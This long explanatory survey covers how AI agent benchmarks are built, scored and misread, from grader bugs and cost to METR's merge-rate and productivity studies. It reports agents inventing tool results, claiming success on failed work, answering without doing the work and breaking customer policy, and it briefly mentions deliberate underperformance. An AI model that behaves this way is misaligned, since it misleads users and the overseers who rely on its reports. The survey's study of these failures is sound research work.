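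The grader and the scaffold were both faulty, and each fault made the other harder to notice. Repairing only the grader changed nothing, because the scaffold was submitting identical records for every model. When only the scaffold was changed, the models' scores separated, but the old grader still gave Llama 0.523 for a submission with no correct records.

The last cell doesn't measure only ability either, because the model also has to type out the whole cleaned set of records. Llama retrieved about 83% of the records in an intermediate version where the scaffold handled the clerical work, so its zero partly reflects that work. The scaffold influences every score. A benchmark's developers can only decide which decisions they want to test and make sure the model makes them.

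ComtradeBench is small and unusual, so other benchmarks may not be this bad. When Zhang and colleagues ran three models in τ-bench's four scaffolds, the same model's score varied by up to 27 points depending on the scaffold. But each combination of model and scaffold had only 15 tasks, so 27 points is four tasks, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

### What benchmark papers disclose

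Readers can account for the scaffold only if someone describes it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began their audit, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, after finding two scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified that were about ten points apart. They spent an afternoon with both reports and still couldn't tell which to cite.

One study scored the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older tests of language models. Each paper got 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it described each of five things, and its overall score is the average of those five scores.

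| Paper | Benchmark version | Scaffold | Model settings | Cost | Types of failure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| WebArena | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| SWE-bench | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Average of the eight agent papers | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Average of the four older tests | 1.00 | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

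AgentBench scored highest of the agent benchmarks, although two of the older tests scored higher. It was the only agent paper to get full marks for reporting failures, because it includes a table of how the runs ended. None of the eight papers reports the cost of running the agents or the exact version of its software environment, which can change later without anyone noticing.

One auditor scored each paper once, and some decisions could have gone the other way. SWE-bench got 0 for its scaffold because the models in that paper didn't have one, and leaving the item out would raise the paper's score to 0.25. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also stress that they scored disclosure, not quality, so a careful experiment can get a low score if the paper leaves out details.

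### What did the answer cost?

The case for reporting cost dates from *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., July 2024), which examined HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Several research groups had built elaborate agents for it that debugged their own code, reflected on mistakes or explored alternative solutions. Kapoor and colleagues compared three of these agents with much simpler strategies. One, called "warming", ran the model's program on the example tests in the problem and, if it failed, asked the model again at a slightly higher temperature, up to five times.

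Warming was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Two of those agents cost over 50% more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times more. None of the papers that introduced them had presented cost as a main result.

Even researchers who don't care about money have to control for spending to find out whether a new idea worked. A language model's answers to the same problem vary, so an agent that can check its work will usually score higher if it tries more often. DeepMind's AlphaCode rose from almost 0% to more than 15% on programming problems with 1,000 tries, and to more than 30% with a million. A higher score may therefore come from a better idea or from a bigger budget, and researchers can't tell which from accuracy alone.

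Kapoor and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against cost. The best agents, those that no other agent or mixture of agents beats on both measures, form a line called the Pareto frontier. An agent below the line is a poor choice at any budget. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that HumanEval is easy, and that debugging and reflection might be more useful on harder problems such as those in SWE-bench.

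The difference between prices hasn't gone away. These three agents from Li and colleagues' study worked on the same 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in PI | 60.3% | $4.66 | $7.73 |
| GPT-6 Astra in DeepSeek Harness | 52.4% | $19.94 | $38.07 |
| Claude Opus 5 in PI | 30.2% | $20.28 | $67.24 |

The first two agents use the same model at the same prices. The agent in DeepSeek Harness called the model 11,879 times, compared with 2,560 times in PI, and processed about six times as much new text. Its lower success rate could be due to chance, but it cost more than four times as much with no visible benefit. Using more tokens can also come with better results. On AgentClinic, the scaffold with the highest success rate on exam cases used almost 12 times as many tokens as the model alone.

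A chart of costs in dollars goes out of date because prices change quickly (OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release). Token counts last longer, but they can put different models on the frontier. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for one of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues counted dollars and for three when they counted tokens. They suggest that buyers should look at dollars, while researchers comparing models may prefer a measure that doesn't depend on a company's pricing. Neither measure includes the wages of whoever checks the agent's work, which could easily exceed the $7.73.

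### How much of a score is luck?

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of all the similar tasks that its developers could have chosen. If an agent solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

A success rate of 80% on 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) = 0.035, or ±3.5 percentage points. GPT-4's 78% in AgentBench's household environment comes from only 50 tasks, so its margin is about ±11 points. GPT-4 might have scored from the high sixties to the high eighties on another 50 tasks of the same kind.

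The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but more than a third of SWE-bench's tasks come from Django. An agent that misunderstands Django will probably fail many of them together, so the true margin is wider.

Comparisons between two agents can be more precise than this, because both attempt the same tasks and only the tasks on which their results differ matter. Suppose one agent solves 20 tasks that the other fails, and fails eight that the other solves. The difference is 12 tasks out of 500, or 2.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±2.1. If the agents had attempted different sets of 500 tasks, the margin would have been about ±5. But readers can calculate the smaller margin only if both developers publish their results for each task.

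Scores also vary by chance from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each combination ten times and found that its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A reported improvement of two or three points on a single run could therefore come from rerunning the same agent.

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't help, because small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can still change which token is most likely. This usually happens within the first few percent of the text, and the agent then follows a different path. Temperature 0 also made DeepSWE-preview much worse. In nano-agent, it solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0, while Devstral-2's score hardly changed. AgentBench tested every model at temperature 0, so its scores may have understated some models more than others.

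Repeating a benchmark averages out the variation between runs, but reducing the uncertainty from the choice of tasks takes more tasks. Devstral-2's score in nano-agent had a standard deviation of 1.1 points from run to run. The formula above, without the factor of 1.96, gives a total uncertainty of about 2.2 points for a single run. About a quarter of the variance (the square of these numbers) therefore came from the runs and the rest from the choice of tasks. Running a benchmark of 50 tasks a hundred times would give a very precise score for those 50 tasks, but we could still infer little from it about how the agent would do on another 50.

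### Succeeding every time

A steady success rate can also hide large changes in which tasks an agent solves. *SWE-agent (2024)*, the paper on an early SWE-bench scaffold, reports six runs with GPT-4 on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The agent solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks in each run, or about 54, but the solved tasks varied between runs, and it solved 98 different tasks at least once.

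Researchers use two measures to describe this. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on a task and its attempts are independent, then:

pass@8 = 1 − 0.2⁸ ≈ 99.9997%

pass^8 = 0.8⁸ ≈ 17%

So an agent that succeeds 80% of the time will complete eight attempts without a failure only about one time in six. Pass@*k* is more useful when a mistake is easy to detect and trying again takes little effort, as when a programmer has good tests. Pass^*k* suits an agent that deals with customers, each of whom gets one attempt.

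That calculation doesn't work for the overall score of a benchmark, whose tasks aren't equally hard. An agent could score 80% by always solving the same four fifths of the tasks, and its pass^8 would then also be 80%. Measuring pass^*k* requires several runs of each task. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate for the task is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. With eight successes in ten runs and *k* = 5, 56 of the 252 possible groups contain only successes, so the estimated pass^5 is 22%. The benchmark's pass^5 is the average over its tasks.

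Bjarnason and colleagues' results show how far real agents are from the simple calculation:

| Agent | Average success rate | That rate to the fifth power | Measured pass^5 | Measured pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 10.3% | 49.1% | 76.2% |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 0.5% | 15.5% | 52.9% |

A success rate alone doesn't show how consistently an agent solves each task. Devstral-2 is much more reliable than its average would suggest if all tasks were equally hard. It consistently solves about half of the tasks, consistently fails about a quarter, and is unpredictable on the rest. DeepSWE-preview is unpredictable on more than a third of the tasks.

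Some unreliability has a specific cause. On ComtradeBench's duplicates task, with the new scaffold, GPT-4o got either everything right or everything wrong in each run. Zhang and colleagues ran it 30 times. It failed in the 16 runs in which it only requested page 0, the wrong page number, and succeeded in the 14 in which it tried another number. GPT-4o ranked fifth of eight models by its average on the benchmark, but its worst result was 0. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, never scored below 0.787, while GPT-5, which had a slightly higher average than Haiku, scored 0 on some runs.

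### Successes that broke the rules

A customer-service agent can cancel the right booking but tell the customer the wrong refund amount. τ-bench's usual check still records a success because the airline's database is correct. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) counted how often successes hid problems like this. They tested GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, four times per task, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer.

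GPT-5 then judged whether the agent in each conversation had followed the company's policy, described the policy correctly, done what it said it had done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's stated wishes and answered every question. Cao and colleagues counted a success only if it passed all six checks.

| | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, ordinary success rate | 79% | 61% | 68% |
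| Retail, with all six checks | 58% | 27% | 16% |
| Airline, ordinary success rate | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Airline, with all six checks | 44% | 30% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of reported successes broke at least one requirement. In retail, Mistral scores higher than Kimi on the ordinary measure but lower on the stricter one. The models also had different faults. GPT-5 sometimes agreed to do something and then never did it, while Mistral got refunds wrong and invented flight details. When an agent has to pass all six checks in all four attempts, the best result is GPT-5's 24% in retail.

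GPT-5 judged its own conversations as well as other models', so its verdicts call for some caution. But the researchers read all 131 airline successes that it had rejected and agreed with it on about 94% of them. Few of those rejections were therefore false alarms, though GPT-5 may have missed violations in the runs it accepted. A more serious limitation is that the six checks treat all violations alike. An unanswered question disqualifies a run just as a forbidden refund does, so the 78% shouldn't be read as the share of Mistral's successes that would have caused serious harm.

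### Reporting on tools that never ran

An agent can also describe the result of an action it didn't take. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) studied 13 agents based on older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with simulated tools such as weather forecasts and calendars. The share of runs in which the agent reported a tool's result without running any tool ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model.

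The scaffold was largely responsible for what looks like dishonesty. It allowed a model to write a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, then accepted the answer and ended the run before making the call. This accounts for 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model ran no tool. The open model Qwen2.5-14B ran tools in 61% of its runs in this scaffold and in 93.5% with a structured interface for calling them. The model still stated a temperature it had no way of knowing, but a different scaffold would often have prevented this.

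The original scoring could miss invented answers because the reference answers only described the tasks ("Weather analysis for Mumbai"), so a made-up forecast could pass by mentioning Mumbai. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate was 63.4% under this scoring, but 5.6% when Gurram checked the tool calls and the reported values.

### Does the agent know when to do nothing?

Every SWE-bench task requires a code change, although real projects get many reports of bugs that someone has already fixed. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and applied the gold patch before giving agents the original issue. The right response was to change nothing except, at most, tests and documentation. The agents could run the code to check for the bug, and the fix was the latest entry in the project's history.

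The five models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B, each run in its developer's scaffold. They changed the code unnecessarily in 35% to 65% of cases. They often hadn't tried to reproduce the bug, but some changed the code even after noticing that it already worked.

Instructions made a large difference for the two models that the researchers studied further. The table gives the share of cases in which each left the code alone:

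| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The issue only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then address it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it or leave the code alone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agents to check for the bug wasn't enough. They also had to be told that doing nothing was acceptable. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that this comes from training, in which nearly every task requires a change.

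The next experiment complicates the explanation that the agents are overeager, because it suggests that they had trouble telling working code from broken code. The researchers took 150 tasks and applied a faulty fix by a weaker model, so that the code still needed work. With only the issue as instruction, Sonnet left the code alone in 70.7% of these cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%, both higher rates than when the bug really was fixed. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of tasks differ and the second was harder. The results also suggest that an instruction mostly changes how often the agents act. The instruction that worked best on fixed bugs made them miss even more of the unfixed ones.

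### How many passes hold up?

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these concerns in one audit of newer models. The audit accepted a recorded pass only if the grader gave the same verdict when rerun, the agent computed or looked up its answer, the agent made no serious false claim about its work, and five repeated runs all got the same result.

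The five models tested on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Of their 84 passes, 19 (22.6%) met all four conditions. On Terminal-Bench 4, with a partly different set of models, 76 of 180 passes (42.2%) met all four.

The other passes may still have been deserved, because the condition about repeated runs is strict. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task will succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time. This condition was the most common reason for rejection on Terminal-Bench, where 68 of the 180 passes failed it, including 21 of Claude Fable 5.1's 43. Passes in which the agent gave an answer without doing the work are more worrying. On Agents' Last Exam, these accounted for one of Claude Opus 5's 22 passes and ten of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21. A person checked all of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases against the trajectories and agreed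 with the verdicts.

A success rate also hides differences between failures. A web agent that admits it couldn't find an answer gets zero, and so does one that books a flight with the wrong credit card, a mistake that appears in Kapoor and colleagues' recordings. Sediqin and colleagues found that agents often claimed success on work that had failed or fallen short. Claude Opus 5 did so on 17 of 97 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 55, although about half of Sonnet's claims were milder exaggerations. For someone deciding how closely to supervise an agent, whether it admits its failures may matter more than a few points of success rate.

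A success rate can also understate a model's ability, because refusing a task or failing it on purpose counts the same as being unable to do it.

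## Do higher scores predict useful work outside the benchmark?

Large differences in score usually reflect real differences in usefulness, but small ones often don't, and no success rate converts directly into an amount of useful work. Some scores are inflated because the grader passes work that doesn't do what the task required, a problem that better graders can correct. Other scores are accurate but measure something narrower than the job, and better graders can't fix that when the benchmark leaves out part of the job, such as writing code that other people can maintain. Agents have also sometimes done far more than their scores would suggest.

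### Would maintainers merge the patches?

METR (2026), a research group that measures the abilities of AI agents, asked four active maintainers to review SWE-bench patches as if they were ordinary pull requests. Two maintain scikit-learn, one maintains Sphinx (which produces documentation) and one maintains pytest (which runs tests). These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

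The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without knowing which patches came from a model.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them years before. METR treats this as a measure of how strict or inconsistent the reviews were, and divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%.

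Even after this adjustment, the models' merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below their SWE-bench scores, with a margin of error of about five points. The models passed the tests on about 56% of the 95 tasks, but the maintainers would have merged the patches for about 21%, or a little over 30% with the adjustment. METR concludes that roughly half of the patches that pass the tests would not be merged.

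The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, which means the tests were too lenient and the score was inflated. Other patches worked, but the code was too long or ignored the project's standards, so passing the tests is only part of what a maintainer needs from a patch.

The mix of reasons changed from model to model. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks, nine more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly rose, because Opus 4 had mostly turned failures into working code of poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more tasks than Opus 4, but its code was better. Judged by scores alone, Opus 4 would have looked like the bigger improvement.

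METR also found that the merge rate was rising about ten points a year more slowly than the SWE-bench score. This is weak evidence, because the difference shrinks to four points, with a very wide margin of error, when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at their release.

The study doesn't show that these agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each had one attempt and got no comments from a reviewer, while the human patches had already been through review. METR expects that better prompts would fix many of the quality problems, and newer models may do better, since the five tested date from 2024 or 2025. But the conditions favoured the agents in one respect, because METR told the maintainers to ignore a lack of tests, even though a real project would usually require them.

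### Did AI tools make programmers faster?

A patch that needs more work can still save a programmer time. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to test whether AI tools save developers time. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Dubach notes in a summary of the trial that the developers thought AI had made them 20% faster.

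The best models at the time could solve 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own, but that evidently didn't guarantee that they would save an expert time. A success rate leaves out the time spent explaining the task, waiting for the agent, and checking and correcting what it wrote, all of which counted in the trial.

The 19% figure applies to the tools of early 2025 and is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks.

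| Trial | Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, original developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer estimates are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks they are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

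For example, a developer might have eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. AI reduces the total from 80 hours to 44, but the trial will find no effect if the developer submits only the eight five-hour tasks.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers. Some participants ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR believes that AI was saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to help substantially. The reanalysis still lacks data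 on the tasks that developers didn't submit.

Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's impressions. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Value may have risen less than speed because people use AI partly for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

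### Programs much larger than a benchmark task

The median SWE-bench fix changes about 15 lines. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used agents to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript software, from Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that many of Bun's bugs came from mistakes in managing memory. Rust's compiler catches many of these mistakes, while Zig relies more on the programmer to avoid them.

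Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file. Two others, which hadn't seen the translator's reasoning, looked for errors, and another applied the corrections. Up to 64 copies worked at once.

At first they kept undoing one another's work with commands that reset shared files, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, some wrote long comments to justify awkward workarounds, and Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any code that needed such a comment. Sumner mostly fixed the process instead of correcting the code by hand.

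The new version passed Bun's entire test suite on all six platforms, including about 60,000 tests on Linux. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers a year, but Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, so his estimate is not independent. The new version is in wide use. Claude Code has run on it since June, which Willison (2026), a software developer, confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the installed program.

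GitHub also used AI to rewrite the software that runs its Copilot agent. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the company moved more than 800,000 lines to Rust in about 14.5 weeks, using 128 pull requests with human review, while it kept releasing new versions. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents.

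Agents worked under different conditions in these projects than they do in benchmarks, so a low score on long tasks is weak evidence of what they can do under an expert's supervision. Leading agents solved fewer than 30% of SWE-Marathon's long tasks in June 2026, a month after Sumner had merged the new Bun. But a benchmark usually gives an agent a limited budget and no help, whereas Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days and stepped in when something went wrong.

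A rewrite also suits agents unusually well. The old program defines exactly what the new one should do, and Bun's tests are written in a third language, so they work on both versions. Sumner effectively had an enormous SWE-bench task with an excellent grader. Nobody had to find out what users wanted or decide which features to add, so the rewrite is strong evidence about the scale of work agents can handle but much weaker evidence about those parts of a programmer's job.

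Even this grader missed some bugs. Sumner lists 19 known bugs that the translation introduced, all since fixed. One came from a line that both added a file to a list and checked the result. The Rust line looked almost the same, but Rust leaves checks of that type out of the released program, so it never added the file.

We also don't know how often such projects fail. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists other recent rewrites at companies such as Shopify, X and Discord, but companies rarely announce the ones they abandon.

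Usage data suggest that very large tasks are still uncommon but becoming more common. Epoch AI studied the public code of OpenAI's Codex and estimated how long each contributor's daily work would have taken an experienced developer without AI. A small but growing share of these daily totals exceeded 24 hours. The estimates are rough because three AI models made them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual Codex users who request at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in 2026. That study counts the tasks people requested, and Codex may not have completed them all.

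### Why did people do worse than the chatbot they consulted?

In medicine, a model's answer helps only if somebody acts on it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They had to name possible conditions and choose one of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

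Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best response to each. Four others listed the relevant conditions. Participants were randomly assigned to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a web search or their own knowledge.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up:

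| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| During the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who used a chatbot. The models alone chose the right response 56.3% of the time on average, while the people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

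About 26 percentage points of the drop came from conversations in which the model never mentioned a relevant condition. In 16 of the 30 conversations Bean and colleagues read, the participant's first message left out important information, though in seven of those the participant supplied more later. The models made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was told to get emergency care.

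At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. The participants' own lists were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7%, so the participants weren't much good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

The models' average of about 95% reflected a real ability to name a relevant condition when given the whole scenario. That ability is narrower than getting the necessary facts from a worried person and helping them understand what to do.

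Bean and colleagues tested whether two kinds of benchmark could predict how well people would do when using a model. The first was a set of 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions as the scenarios given to participants. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. The second replaced the participants with simulated ones, using a technique adapted from AgentClinic and another benchmark. The simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real ones. Their results also varied much less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated participants chose the right response or all ten chose a wrong one.

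Simulated and real participants found the right condition in different scenarios. With only ten scenarios per model, though, the margins of error are too wide to rule out a modest relationship. The comparison also tests only whether a simulation predicts which scenarios are hard. Three models are too few to show whether it would pick the best of several chatbots.

The study tested models from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but don't know whether the people using them would benefit. The participants also weren't ill. People with real symptoms could describe them in more detail than a written scenario does, but might also be too frightened to think clearly.

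Medical training doesn't remove the problem entirely. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which physicians with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than those without one. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it. A hospital that bought either system for its benchmark score would have gained less than the score suggested, even though the score was correct.

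### GDPval and professional work

OpenAI designed the benchmark GDPval to test models on tasks closer to paid work. Professionals write tasks from their own fields, and experts grade the results. This avoids some of SWE-bench's problems, since the tasks aren't copied from public websites and an expert can recognize a good solution that the task writer hadn't thought of.

GDPval's tasks are still self-contained, whereas much of the difficulty of office work lies in finding out what a client wants, noticing that a colleague's figures are wrong, or revising a document after the third round of comments. A model's GDPval score could be accurate even if the model struggles with all of these. METR found that passing results on SWE-bench are often not ready to use, and it suspects the same is true of a version of GDPval.

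OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), published in December, examines how business customers use the company's most capable models. For 19 types of department, such as engineering and sales, it compares how much GPT-5.6 improved on the relevant GDPval tasks with how quickly the department's use of such models grew. The correlation was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026).

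A correlation of 0.34 means the differences in GDPval gains account for about 12% of the variation in growth (0.34² ≈ 0.12). With only 19 departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.14 to 0.69, so there may be no relationship. The researchers say benchmarks may help forecast usage but miss many of the factors that influence it. Usage is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. A department may send more requests because the model solves more of its problems, or because it has to repeat requests to get a usable answer.

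GDPval's choice of work is also disputed. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing fields by their share of the economy is a mistake, because many tasks will never justify the price of the best models. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect those models to be most valuable, including chip design, law and finance. It leaves out government and real estate. When *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced the benchmark in early November, the best model scored 12%.

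GDPx is a rival benchmark, so its makers have a reason to criticize GDPval, but their selection of tasks does suit a company deciding whether to pay for the most expensive model. It would be a poor guide to how much of the whole economy's work AI can do, and a broad sample like GDPval's makes more sense for that purpose. A score of 12% on GDPx therefore doesn't contradict a much higher score on GDPval, and neither score measures the share of a professional's job that a model could take over.

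## Which parts of scientific research have been turned into agent benchmarks?

Many benchmarks test whether an agent can analyse data, rerun published analyses or improve machine-learning models. Fewer require the agent to form a hypothesis and design experiments to test it, and most of those take place in simulated worlds. None of the benchmarks below has the agent handle real laboratory equipment.

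### Finding and reading papers

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) combines 11 benchmarks, with more than 2,400 problems, into a suite that runs from literature search to complete research projects. Five of the 11 concern literature. In PaperFindingBench, for example, the agent must find papers that match a description, which can combine a topic with details such as the author or year, according to *Literature Understanding Benchmarks* by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which created the suite. Other parts include multiple-choice questions about biology papers, questions that need a long written answer, and tables that compare several papers. Programs mark the biology questions, and LLM judges mark the rest against rubrics.

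Agents that search the scientific literature are hard to compare fairly because a weak model can beat a strong one if it has a better search engine. New papers may also contain the answers. AstaBench therefore gives every agent the same search tools and hides papers published after a cut-off date.

The suite covers every stage that can be done on a computer, but not evenly:

| Stage | Benchmarks in the suite | Test problems |
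|---|---|---|
| Finding and reading papers | 5 | 617 |
| Writing and running code | 3 | 982 |
| Analysing data | 1 | 239 |
| Complete research projects | 2 | 80 |

A single set of programming exercises, DS-1000, supplies 900 of these 1,918 problems. Benchmarks that cover only computer science supply 1,392, or 73%.

In 2025, Bragg and colleagues tested 57 agents on a suite of scientific research benchmarks and concluded that AI was "far from solving the challenge of science research assistance." That conclusion is already out of date for at least one part of the suite, CORE-Bench, which its maintainers have since declared solved.

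### Analysing data

*ScienceAgentBench* (2024) has 102 tasks from 44 published papers. Nine senior PhD students and professors checked the tasks. The agent gets a question and some data, and must write a program that does the analysis. In tests by Kapoor and colleagues in 2025, OpenAI's o3 had the best score, 33.3%. Claude Opus 4.1 cost almost three times as much to run and solved six fewer tasks, for a score of 27.4%.

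The benchmark's developers tested only this skill. They argue that researchers should assess each skill separately to understand where agents fail, and that automating tedious analysis would save scientists hours of work. *InquiTree* (2026) objects that when the goal is fixed in advance, the agent works as a technician, not an investigator. Both points are fair. The benchmark is useful to scientists who want an agent for technical work, but its score shouldn't be read as a measure of discovery.

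Terminal-Bench-Science covers more fields. Researchers contributed its 70 tasks from their own work. One task is to use satellite images to classify 40 lakes in Greenland by how they drained, and another is to identify the cell types in melanoma samples. The grader runs tests on the files the agent produces. When the benchmark launched in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 30.0%. By October, GPT-6 Astra had reached 68.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 63.3%, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*.

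The low scores at launch were partly deliberate. According to Terminal-Bench, scientists submitted 920 proposals, and reviewers turned down tasks the best systems could already solve easily. They calibrated the release against Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the benchmark consists of tasks that were hard for those two models. An equally good model with different weaknesses might have scored higher. This effect was probably small, because Claude Fable 5 scored only 21.4% at launch, but it is a reason not to read 30.0% as the share of scientific computing that agents could do in August.

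The score also depends on who runs the test. OpenAI reports 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra, close to the leaderboard's figure, but 52.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, which scores 40.0% on the leaderboard.

### Reproducing a published result

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a paper's results, which means getting the same findings from the original data with the original methods. It uses packages of code and data from papers in computer science, medicine and the social sciences. On the hardest level, the agent gets the code, the data and a README file. It has to install the right software, run the analysis and answer questions about the output, such as which group of patients had the highest median on some measure. The grader checks the answers. The benchmark's developers had already confirmed that every result can be reproduced.

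These are the scores of four models in the Claude Code scaffold, from Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Code*:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% |

The last score was too low because the grader had rejected some correct answers. Nicholas Carlini, who had submitted the scaffold, told the maintainers about this. They spent three days checking his results and then declared the benchmark solved, as they explain in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

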